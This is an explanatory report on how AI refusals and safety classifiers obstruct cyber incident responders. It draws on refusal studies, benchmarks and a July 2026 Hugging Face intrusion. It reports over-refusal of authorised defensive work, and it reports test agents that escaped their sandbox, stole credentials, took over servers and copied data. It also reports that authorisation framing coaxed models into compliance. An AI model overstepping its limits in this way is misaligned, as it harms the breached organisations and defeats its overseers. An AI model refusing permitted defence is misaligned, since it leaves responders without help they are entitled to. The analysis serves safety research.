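# How AI Refusals Can Block Cyber Defenders During Live Incidents

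## What incident responders ask of AI models, and why models refuse

Companies that sell access to large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use training and filters to block requests that could help someone break into a computer. Incident responders work with the same material as attackers: malware, stolen passwords, the commands an intruder typed, and exploit code, which takes advantage of a flaw in software. A model may therefore refuse to help them too. The problem drew wide attention in July 2026, when providers' filters blocked staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, who were analysing an intrusion into their own systems, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

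Incident responders are the people or teams, in-house or hired, who investigate, contain and repair intrusions. Suppose a responder finds a long, scrambled command in a company's server log and asks an AI model what it does and how it survives a restart. An attacker who bought the same tool and wants to adapt it could send the same request word for word. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Scale AI, gives a shorter example: "how does this persistence mechanism work?" Persistence is an intruder's way of keeping access to a machine. A responder needs the answer to remove the mechanism, but an attacker could use it to install one. Requests like these, whose answers would help both sides, are called dual-use.

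Here, a refusal means any denial of help by an AI system, whether it comes from the model, a filter around it or a switch to a weaker model. A false refusal is one where the request was legitimate and authorised.

### The work of a live incident

A live incident lasts from the first sign of an intrusion until the attacker is out and the damage is known. Responders detect the intrusion, determine its scope, contain it, remove the attacker and restore systems, though these stages overlap. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that teams usually finished within a day or two when the previous edition appeared in 2012, but that recovery now often takes weeks or months.

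Detection means deciding whether odd events in the logs amount to an intrusion. The logs contain far more events than people can read, so the guide recommends software that cuts them down to a manageable number. A language model can do part of this sorting by grouping related alerts and explaining why an alert looks suspicious.

Scoping establishes what the intruder did and on which machines. Responders give the model large volumes of commands, malware, exploit code, stolen credentials and traffic to the attacker's control server. They ask it to decode payloads (the parts of malicious programs that do the harm, often disguised), put events in order and list every password and access token the intruder touched. Hugging Face's team also wanted to separate real damage from decoy activity. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on unchecked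 machines.

During containment, the team stops the attack from spreading by isolating machines, disabling accounts and cutting the malware's connection to its control server. To do this, it needs the addresses and file names that identify the attack. A model can extract these from a malware sample and turn them into detection rules, the patterns that security software looks for in files and network traffic. During removal, the team deletes the malware and fixes the flaws that let it in. A responder may ask a model for every place where that kind of malware could hide a copy of itself, or for a working exploit to test whether a patch works. The exploit request is hard to distinguish from a request for an attack. During recovery, the team restores systems from clean backups, changes passwords and tightens settings. A model can search the backups for traces of the intruder or draft the new configuration.

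Providers restrict some of these tasks but not others. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* left alert triage and the patching of known flaws open to every user, but warned that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation. The type of task doesn't reliably predict whether a model will refuse, however. In a student competition, Campbell and colleagues found no refusals for log analysis but a 43.8% refusal rate for system hardening, which is purely protective. Yet filters stopped Hugging Face's responders while they were analysing logs, which were full of real attack commands.

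### Where a refusal can arise

A refusal can come from the model's own training. Developers reward a model for turning down harmful requests, and it also learns to decline other requests that resemble them. OpenAI, for example, trained its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials. The model sees only the text of the request, the earlier conversation and any instructions the customer's software has added. Responders and attackers can both write that the company has authorised the work, and the model cannot tell from the text who is telling the truth.

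The wording of a request still affects whether a model refuses it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a request that differ only in their opening lines. Both ask a model to search a company's cloud storage for files with names suggesting passwords, download them and wipe the audit logs. Three leading models refused one version and complied with the other. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, conclude that providers should judge requests by their technical content, because an attacker can claim any purpose.

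Safeguard classifiers are separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs and can block or reroute them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* listed two kinds of activity that such classifiers blocked: "prohibited use", such as writing ransomware, which has almost no defensive purpose, and "high risk dual use", such as exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic acknowledged that high risk dual use has legitimate defensive applications, but blocked it by default unless the customer had applied for an exemption.

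Classifiers can use more than a single message. OpenAI has added classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity, and for GPT-6 Astra it improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations. Using that context helps against an attacker who splits a job into innocent-looking pieces. It is less clear that it helps a responder, whose recent conversations may cover a whole night of work on malware.

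A classifier does not always end the exchange. Anthropic's account of its biology safeguards says that when a classifier fires on Fable 5, the request goes to a less capable model. In June 2026, Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* described the same arrangement for cybersecurity and cited Anthropic's figure that fallbacks across cybersecurity, biology and chemistry occur in under 5% of sessions. OpenAI leaves the choice to the user, who may be able to retry on a faster, weaker version while an extra safety check runs on GPT-5.6. Either way, the responder may get an answer, but it comes from a model less able to analyze difficult malware, and the switch provides no new information about who is asking.

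The bluntest measure is to suspend access for an entire account. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the rules for customers who connect their own software to its models, a customer whose traffic crosses certain thresholds of suspicious activity can temporarily lose access. If the customer has not given each user a separate identifier, the whole organisation may lose it. OpenAI tells customers who need access back before a 7-day period ends to contact its support staff. A milder measure, introduced with GPT-5.6, adds extra checks to every request from an account with many recent flags, including requests unrelated to security. At this level, the provider knows whose account it is and how often the filters have flagged its requests, but not why. High volume probably works against a careful responder, because a thorough investigation involves submitting many attack commands in a short time.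 OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work.

Most of what distinguishes a responder from an intruder is not in the conversation. Milner and Weinberger, who work at the security company Echo, argue in their opinion piece *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don't have* that the difference lies in who issues a command, which system they control and what authority they have. Under a verified access scheme, a provider can learn some of this by checking people in advance, then relax refusals for those who pass. Anthropic warned, however, that approved users may still run into blocks on legitimate work.

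Except for the training, these mechanisms are part of the provider's service, so they apply only to hosted models, which customers use through that service and under its rules. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model on their own machines without the provider's filters. The model keeps its trained refusals, although a skilled user can remove them with further training.

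### The threshold trade-off

A typical classifier scores each request by how likely it is to be harmful, and the system refuses requests that score above a threshold set by the provider. The system can wrongly refuse a legitimate request that scores above the threshold (a false refusal) or answer a malicious one that scores below it (missed misuse). As long as the scores of the two groups overlap, lowering the threshold stops more attackers but also refuses more defenders.

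In a hypothetical example, a classifier screens 10,000 security requests, 100 of which come from attackers. At a lenient threshold, it refuses 5% of the legitimate requests and misses 20% of the malicious ones, so it wrongly refuses 495 requests and lets 20 malicious ones through. At a strict threshold, it refuses 15% of the legitimate requests and misses 5% of the malicious ones, so it wrongly refuses 1,485 and lets 5 malicious ones through. The strict threshold stops 15 more malicious requests but also refuses 990 more legitimate ones.

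A model should refuse a request when the expected harm of answering exceeds the expected benefit. Let *p* be the probability that the request is malicious, *H* the harm done by answering an attacker and *B* the benefit of answering a defender. Refusing is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the model should refuse whenever *p* is above 1%. Linder and colleagues give a reason to think the ratio of harm to benefit can be high, since a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of all damage.

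*H* should count only the harm that the answer adds, so if an attacker could get nine-tenths of the same help elsewhere, *H* falls to a tenth of its original value and the break-even probability rises from 1% to about 9%. The break-even probability also rises during a live incident, because *B* is larger when an answer may save a network, but a filter with no sign of the incident applies the ordinary threshold.

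Better classifiers and models can reduce both harmful answers and mistaken refusals at once, which moving a threshold cannot do. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones, though that result was not specific to cybersecurity. But if a responder and an attacker send identical text with identical context, any classifier that works on text alone must give both the same score, so telling them apart requires information from outside the conversation.

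A provider could report a low false-positive rate and still turn away many responders, depending on how it defines a false positive. Anthropic defines one as a classifier firing on content outside the scope of what it was built to catch. Exploit work falls inside that scope, so blocking a responder who is testing a patch may count as correct operation, although it is a false refusal as this report uses the term. Even by its own definition, Anthropic did not include cybersecurity among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Anthropic has also acknowledged that, out of caution, Fable 5's safeguards block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous.

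### The asymmetry argument

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the company's safeguards as a way to impede attackers while making the same capabilities as easily available as possible to defenders. The asymmetry argument is that refusals do the reverse and hinder defenders more than attackers. Campbell and colleagues make most of this argument, Milner and Weinberger present it to a general audience, and Hugging Face titled part of its disclosure "The asymmetry problem". The argument rests on five premises, each of which can be tested against evidence.

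1. Defenders' requests resemble attackers' requests. The direct test is to collect real requests from both groups, remove the names and stated purposes, and see whether experts can sort them. If they cannot, the premise stands. It weakens if responders' requests carry marks that a filter could use and an attacker could not cheaply copy. The overlap is probably not total, since the experts who worked with Linder and colleagues judged that wiping audit logs, for instance, is unusual in routine defence.

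2. The filter cannot see authority. Evidence for this would be that truthful statements of authorisation fail to reduce refusals, or that false ones reduce them just as well. A scheme that lets verified responders through and keeps others out would count against it. Timing matters here, because Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets a target of two days for deciding on access for defensive work, and a team that applies only after discovering an intrusion has to wait.

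3. Defenders depend on hosted models. Surveys could establish how many security teams keep an open-weight model installed and tested, and trials could compare its performance with that of hosted models on incident work. If ordinary teams could switch within an hour and lose nothing, the premise would fail.

4. Attackers can get comparable help elsewhere. Campbell and colleagues argue that attackers can choose models without refusals, train refusals away or trick a hosted model into answering. Records of attackers' own sessions are better evidence than argument, because they can reveal which models an attacker used, how often those models refused and what the attacker did next. Attackers who gave up after a refusal, or ended up with worse tools, would count against the premise.

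5. The delay does real damage. Nelson and colleagues warn that when a team postpones containment in order to watch an intruder, the intruder may gain further access or compromise other systems. A refusal has the same effect only if containment is waiting for the analysis that it holds up. A timed record of the response would settle the matter in a given case, if it included the time lost to refusals and the intruder's actions in those hours. Where the intruder was already out, the cost is smaller: a longer wait to learn what was taken and whom to warn.

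The third and fourth premises are in tension. If an open-weight model is good enough for an attacker, it should be good enough for a responder, who can download the same files. Both premises can hold only if something prevents responders from switching models as attackers do. Campbell and colleagues point to the constraints on organisations, and Milner and Weinberger expect professional security teams to rely on governed platforms. An attacker also chooses the date and can spend weeks assembling tools, while a responder may learn of the intrusion in the middle of the night. An organisation can reduce that disadvantage by installing and testing a model beforehand, as Hugging Face now advises.

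## Refusals measured in a student cyber-defence competition

In the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Campbell and colleagues collected 2,390 requests for help that the students wrote during the competition. AI models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. All the students were authorised defenders, so in principle every refusal was a false refusal.

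Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The total of 2,390 covers all three models together, so they may not have received the same requests, and part of the gap between them may come from what the students asked. Each conversation contains only one request and one answer, so the data cannot show whether a student got help by asking again.

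### How the study detected refusals

Campbell and colleagues used a program that searched each answer for set phrases, such as "I'm unable to", references to policies and warnings about misuse. A single match counted as a refusal. They also meant to count "degraded assistance", meaning generic advice without usable details, but none of the published phrases would catch a vague, politely worded answer.

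The program also counted some answers that were not refusals. "Potentially malicious" and "could be used for" are both on its list, and a helpful explanation of a malware sample might contain either. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026), a study of security agents, counts a response as a refusal only if the model openly declines all or a necessary part of the task for reasons of safety, policy or misuse. By that standard, "I'm unable to connect to your server" is a technical failure. The program's looser standard probably inflates the refusal figure for malware analysis most.

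Three of the researchers checked the program by labelling 200 answers themselves. The program had flagged 50% of them as refusals, compared with 35% by the researchers' majority vote. Campbell and colleagues concluded that their published rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't quite follow, because the program flagged only 12% of the full data. The sample must therefore contain far more refusals than usual, although the paper calls it random. The program's labels matched the researchers' on 80% of the sample, which implies about 35 false alarms among the 100 flagged answers and 5 missed refusals among the other 100. Over the whole dataset, those error rates would produce about 102 false alarms and 105 missed refusals, which nearly cancel out. An overall rate near 12% is plausible, but roughly a third of the flagged answers may not be refusals.

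### Which requests the models refused

A second set of keyword searches sorted the students' requests by vocabulary, task and whether the student claimed to have permission.

| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| With an offensive term | 30.5% |
| Without an offensive term | 11.2% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
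| Log analysis | 0% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |
| Claim removed by rephrasing | 13.7% |

The offensive terms were eleven words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Requests containing at least one of them were refused 2.72 times as often as the rest. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent, but they compared all requests with such a word to all requests without one, rather than matching them in pairs. A student who writes "payload" is probably asking for something different from a student who wants a firewall rule. The appendix describes a test that removes the offensive terms from the same requests, but the published rewriting instructions keep those terms and remove claims of authorisation instead. It is therefore still unclear whether the words themselves cause refusals.

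The 43.8% refusal rate for hardening may come from very few requests, since 7 refusals out of 16 would give the same percentage. The program also checked categories in a fixed order, with log analysis last, and put each request into the first one that matched. If a student asked for help searching a log for malware, that request counted as malware analysis. The zero refusal rate for log analysis therefore covers only log requests that mentioned none of the earlier topics, which may be why it contrasts with the blocked log analysis at Hugging Face.

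Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but reported no result. The study therefore provides no evidence that refusals lowered any team's score, or that teams with more refusals lost control of more machines. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of the field, cautions that one dataset of this kind cannot be used to estimate defenders' access to AI in general and does not identify what caused the refusals.

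### Claims of authorisation

Some students told the models that they were on the blue team (the defenders) or taking part in a competition. These claims seem to have made refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that included such a claim and 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. A justification may draw the model's attention to how sensitive the request is, or models may have learned to treat such claims as a trick because attackers so often pretend to have permission.

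A simpler possibility is that students explained themselves when they knew a request looked bad. To separate the effect of the claim from that of the task, Campbell and colleagues had a language model rewrite requests without the claim while keeping the technical content. In one case, a student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, as practice for a competition try-out. Llama refused the original request but gave a full answer after the rewrite turned the try-out into a "cybersecurity challenge". Across the requests with claims, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7% after rewriting.

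The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence than the raw comparison because the task stays roughly the same. However, the models had already refused the requests that were rewritten. A model's answers vary between attempts, so some of those requests would have succeeded if the researchers had sent them again unchanged, and they report no such control. The numbers are also small. The published rates imply that about 125 requests contained a claim, so the whole improvement is about ten requests. The study's most dramatic figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both a claim and an offensive term, appears to be five out of ten.

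Later experiments do not show a consistent effect. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of vulnerability research, added a short explanation to 50 tasks. In one version the user worked on the software's own security team, and in another the user was testing a client's system with written authorisation. Adding an explanation reduced the number of lower-risk requests that Claude Opus 5.5 answered from 39 of 73 to between 27 and 37, depending on the version. Three other models hardly changed, and GPT-5.6 Terra became more likely to carry out high-risk requests.

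An explanation can also help someone who is lying. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models from 2025 and 2026 a set of deliberately vulnerable practice pages. When the pages appeared under a real organisation's web address, refusal rates ranged from 3% to 100%, and four models refused at least 99% of the time, although the tests were harmless. The researchers then placed similar flaws in pages of real production websites, and six of the eight models refused at most 5% of those tasks. They found that adding a "scope" and "rules of engagement", the terms that define an authorised security test, was very effective at getting models to comply.

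The experiments support the premise that models and filters cannot determine who has authority. They don't establish that an honest explanation generally makes a refusal more likely. A responder who gets a refusal might reasonably try the request with and without an explanation.

### Why meaning predicted refusals better than keywords

Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. Some classifiers received only keyword labels, while others received a prompt embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

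Embeddings reached 0.827. Offensive terms and claims of authorisation together reached only 0.572, even though offensive terms nearly tripled the refusal rate, because few requests contained such terms. The reported rates imply that about 118 requests had an offensive term and that the models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 refusals, seven-eighths of the total, were for requests with none of the eleven words, so the keywords were of little use to a classifier.

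Refused requests also clustered by meaning. On average, the models refused 32.7% of the ten requests nearest in meaning to a refused one, compared with 12.3% of the ten nearest to an answered one. Campbell and colleagues infer that models learn to refuse requests in a region of meaning close to harmful material, which also contains defenders' questions about attacks. But an embedding also captures a request's topic and difficulty. It could help a classifier predict the detector's mistakes, if answers about malware tend to contain "potentially malicious".

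Other studies have also found that safeguards can block harmless requests. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal activity and found that, at their original thresholds, the main ones blocked most harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones. Alternatives that blocked fewer harmless requests missed many harmful ones. In a small case study of Claude Opus 4.6, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that prompts with a security framing triggered refusals even when the code contained no malware. The model refused readable code with malware-like functions in all three trials, but fully decoded scrambled malware.

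### Measurements on newer models

All three models in the competition study date from 2024, and the study looked for refusals in the text the models wrote. By late 2026, most refusals were instead blocks by a provider's filter or switches to a weaker model. These made up 99.5% of the 5,614 refusals that Saebo and colleagues recorded from seven hosted models made by Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI has its own refusal benchmark, but outside researchers have compared several companies' models on the same tasks.

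For each of 430 vulnerabilities, Saebo and colleagues made three requests: find and explain a flaw in the code, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write a working exploit. Security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher ratings meaning that less work would remain to turn it into an attack. The researchers treated the analysis requests and proofs of concept rated 1 or 2 as safe, and everything else as risky.

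Five of the seven hosted models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. GPT-6 Astra came closest to a sensible boundary. It refused only 5 of the 430 analysis requests, but it also refused every proof of concept, including the 157 safe ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was the strictest, and its overall refusal rate implies that it refused about half of the analysis requests as well. The older Claude Opus 4.8 refused safe proofs of concept more often than risky ones (93.0% versus 75.8%). Three open-weight models each refused at most 10 of 1,290 requests and completed a larger share of the safe work than any hosted model.

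Each model had one attempt at each request, and the tasks were vulnerability research, which is only part of incident response. But responders need a proof of concept to check whether a patch works, and at default settings five of these hosted models refused to write even a harmless one.

Models refused far less often when investigating logs. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models the logs of a website defacement and a ransomware attack at a fictional company, with tools for searching them. Claude Fable 5 had refusals in 5 of 93 runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 2 and the GPT-5.6 models in none. On offensive hacking puzzles, Fable 5 refused all 117 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. The researchers ran the GPT-5.6 models before and after OpenAI verified their account, so a team without verification may see some refusals. Still, this is the best evidence that newer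 filters allow much of an investigator's work.

A model's refusal rate can differ greatly from one kind of test to another. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerability discovery, Anthropic's filters intervened in 25.0% of runs with Opus 4.8 and 42.4% of runs with Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused nearly all of the hacking puzzles, had no refusals in 91 runs. The models ran in different agent software, which may explain some of the difference between them.

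*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 89 command-line tasks. OpenAI's filter flagged 43 of 801 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's flagged 39 of 801 with Opus 5. The subject of the task mattered most, since all the flags across five affected models fell on 16 of the 89 tasks. Chance also played a part, because OpenAI's filter sometimes stopped one attempt at a task and let an identical attempt through. OpenAI's coding tool retried automatically, and 25 of its 43 flagged runs finished. All 39 flagged runs with Opus 5 ended at the refusal. In 27.6% of runs with Fable 5, at least one request was sent to a weaker model, with no indication to the agent.

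A human responder who gets a random refusal loses a few seconds and tries again. A refusal matters more when an agent is working alone. Campbell and colleagues warn that such an agent could fail silently and report a job as complete while the system remains exposed. The runs that ended at a refusal show that the work can stop there, but none of these studies measured false reports of success during an incident.

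### Deciding by what an answer would do

Campbell and colleagues want developers to build models that reason about what the user intends. Linder and colleagues would rather ignore stated intent and rate what the answer would accomplish. They asked security experts to label requests by technical substance alone, then revised the categories whenever two similar requests seemed to deserve different decisions. They ended up with five ratings:

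- Offensive action contribution: how much of an attack the answer would carry out.
- Offensive risk: how much harm that attack could do, including how far it could spread and how hard it would be to reverse.
- Technical complexity: how much expertise the answer would supply.
- Defensive benefit: how much the answer could improve the security of the user's systems.
- Expected frequency for legitimate users: how often defenders make such requests.

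A model that only scans a private codebase for common flaws contributes little to an attack. Its contribution is meaningful if it also writes an exploit for the flaws it finds, and nearly complete if it then finds targets on the internet and runs the exploit against them. A provider combines the ratings into a policy based on how much risk it accepts. The strictest example policy in the paper allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate.

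The ratings can distinguish between requests that look alike. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to make a script run whenever someone logs into a Windows computer. In another, a user asks how to make software load every time a Cisco Meraki network device starts. Both requests describe persistence, and they are classified identically under three standard models of cyberattacks. The experts rated the Windows request as less risky, technically simpler and more common in legitimate work, so a provider could answer that request and refuse the Meraki one.

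This would stop a new opening line from changing the decision. Linder and colleagues did not measure refusal rates under any of their policies, so it is unknown how many false refusals this would prevent. They also have no automatic way to assign the ratings, and experts sometimes disagree. When Saebo and colleagues had experts rate proofs of concept on their simpler four-point scale, pairs of experts gave the same rating 52.5% of the time and agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. An attacker could also split a job into small requests that each receive a harmless rating.

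The frequency rating is especially hard to apply to live incidents, because work that is rare on an ordinary day may be routine during an intrusion. The experts rated the request to search cloud storage for passwords as unusual for legitimate users, but Linder and colleagues acknowledge that similar actions may arise in rare audits or incident responses. A policy based on ordinary practice would count the rarity of such a request against a responder.

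Responders and attackers can send the same text, so Linder and colleagues suggest tiers of access, from basic registration to full identity checks, with a more permissive policy at each higher tier. They also suggest partial answers instead of refusals. For example, a model could explain how an exploit works without supplying one that runs.

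## Hugging Face, July 2026: responders refused while analysing an intrusion

The measurements so far come from a competition and benchmarks, but in July 2026, responders at Hugging Face ran into refusals while investigating a real intrusion. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face did not know this when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged it on 21 July. Hugging Face's most detailed account is *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline that four of the company's staff published on 27 July.

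### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' refusals and left out the classifiers that guard its public products to measure the most the models could do. In a later technical report, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

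The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, JFrog's package store, which OpenAI hosted internally. From 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's data and solutions, so they searched there. One agent took over an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open to the public, and the agents used it as a base. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others.

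The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users, on 11 July. Programs called workers automatically process the datasets that users upload. One agent uploaded a dataset that made a worker open its own local files and return their contents, including credentials. A second flaw let agents run their own commands. According to OpenAI's report, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They eventually ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reported that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym, in a summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

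Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters of related actions. The earliest dates from 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last from 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a detailed account by a technology company, breaks the total down by day:

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
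|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox and setting up a command channel |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entering production and spreading between servers |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, securing continued access and cleaning up |

Early reports differed on how long the intrusion lasted, and Hugging Face later corrected its own wording. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the recovered campaign ran for about four and a half days, but the agents spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face. More than a quarter of the recovered actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents got in.

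### A missed alert and the cut-off

Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts. Hugging Face credited the system with exposing the attack by connecting separate signals and flagging the compromise, though it seems to have done so late. According to noze, several security tools had picked up signs of the agents, but the system failed to raise the alerts' priority, so nobody had a full view of the attack while it was running.

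The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. On Thursday 16 July, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, which suggests Monday 13 July, about two days after the break-in. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

On 13 July the security team cut off the agents' network access. By then the attack had slowed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the evaluation group METR carried out partly at OpenAI's offices, found that many agents' runs had stopped early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine. Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the affected credentials. It also began replacing other passwords and keys as a precaution. Neither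 Hugging Face nor noze mentions a refusal during detection or containment.

While stopping the intrusion, the team retrieved some of the agents' own logs from their base on Modal. The logs listed commands the agents had run, which Hugging Face matched against its own platform records. Victims rarely get to see an attacker's logs. These were also full of attack artefacts, which is why the next step went wrong.

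### What Claude refused

Hugging Face needed to learn what the agents had touched, but reconstructing thousands of actions by hand was impractical, so the responders planned to have AI agents work through the log. They began with hosted models, which meant submitting large volumes of attack commands, exploit code and control-server traffic. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests.

Hugging Face did not name the models in its first disclosure, but its timeline of 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the Fortune reporter Forlini (2026) quotes a passage saying that the models "refused a large part of that work". According to noze's summary, the safeguards treated reverse-engineering an exploit (taking it apart to see how it works) the same as launching one.

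"A large part" implies that Claude did some of the work. The disclosure and these two accounts of the timeline don't give the model versions, the number of requests refused or the wording of any refusal. They also don't make clear whether the models themselves refused or a classifier intervened. Some of the refusals may have been switches to a weaker model, since AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passed cybersecurity queries to an older one. Anthropic had added safeguards to Fable on 1 July, so the responders were using it within two weeks of that change.

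So many refusals are surprising, because Fable 5 seldom refused in the log investigations that Kassianik and colleagues tested. The difference is probably due in large part to the material. A responder would call both jobs log analysis, but the models in those tests had to search logs, while Hugging Face needed a model to unscramble and explain working exploit code, which is closer to malware analysis.

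Hugging Face wrote of "providers" in the plural, but the only models it reportedly named are Anthropic's. It is unclear whether the responders also tried GPT-5.6, or whether they told Claude that they were defending their own systems. The incident therefore doesn't show whether an honest explanation helps avoid a refusal.

### The switch to GLM-5.2

The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released about a month earlier by the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. Fortune (2026) cited reports that it was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Hugging Face ran a compressed version, which needed less memory, on its own servers.

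Much of the evidence was unreadable at first because the agents had hidden the data they were moving by cutting it into pieces, scrambling it with a key and compressing it. GLM-5.2 helped the responders work out this scheme and decode most of the payloads. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets, while applying the agents' key found four times as many.

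Once the payloads were decoded, the analysis agents reconstructed the order of events and listed the credentials the intruders had used or taken. They also extracted the addresses and other traces that identify the attack, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The responders also used GLM-5.2 to build an interface for browsing the agents' actions. Hugging Face estimated that the work took hours instead of the usual days. That estimate compares AI analysis with manual analysis, not GLM-5.2 with an unrestricted Claude.

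The switch is evidence that defenders do not always need hosted models. An open-weight model worked well enough for Hugging Face to publish a detailed reconstruction two weeks later. But few companies could switch as easily. Hugging Face's business is hosting models like GLM-5.2, and it had the hardware and staff to run one at short notice. A hospital or a small manufacturer might not have the hardware or the staff.

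### How much time the refusals cost

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after containing the attack, although several headlines gave the impression that the model had stopped it. Examples are Shen's *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) and an AsiaOne headline that credits Chinese AI with a role in "stopping" the agent. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face cut off the attacker and then tried hosted models for the log analysis. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) also places GLM-5.2 in the forensic review after containment.

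The refusals therefore delayed scoping. There is no evidence that they delayed containment or helped the agents get any further. The incident was still live when the refusals occurred, because Hugging Face did not yet know the extent of the damage.

In its disclosure, Hugging Face gave no figure for the time lost to the refusals, and neither noze nor Forlini reports one from the technical timeline. The agents' last recorded action came on the afternoon of 13 July, and by 16 July Hugging Face could describe the finished log analysis. If the analysis began after that last action, the failed attempts, the switch to GLM-5.2 and the analysis itself together took little more than three days. The refusals could have delayed the work by anything from less than an hour to a couple of days. Part of any delay was probably spent setting up GLM-5.2, since Hugging Face's advice to have such a model ready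 in advance suggests that it did not have one ready itself.

The missed alert probably did more harm. It left the agents inside production for about two days, while they took over servers and copied private data. noze puts even more weight on ordinary configuration mistakes, such as a shared credential with administrator rights over several groups of servers.

A delay in scoping can still be dangerous, because a team cannot revoke a stolen credential that it does not know about. The agents had taken a signing key that let them create valid access tokens, as well as a key to Hugging Face's private network. An intruder with working keys could have returned after being cut off. A simple search would have missed three-quarters of the stolen secrets, so the decoding mattered for keeping the agents out as well as for reconstructing the attack. Hugging Face reduced the risk by replacing credentials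 as a precaution, which a team can do before it has finished reading the logs. When OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

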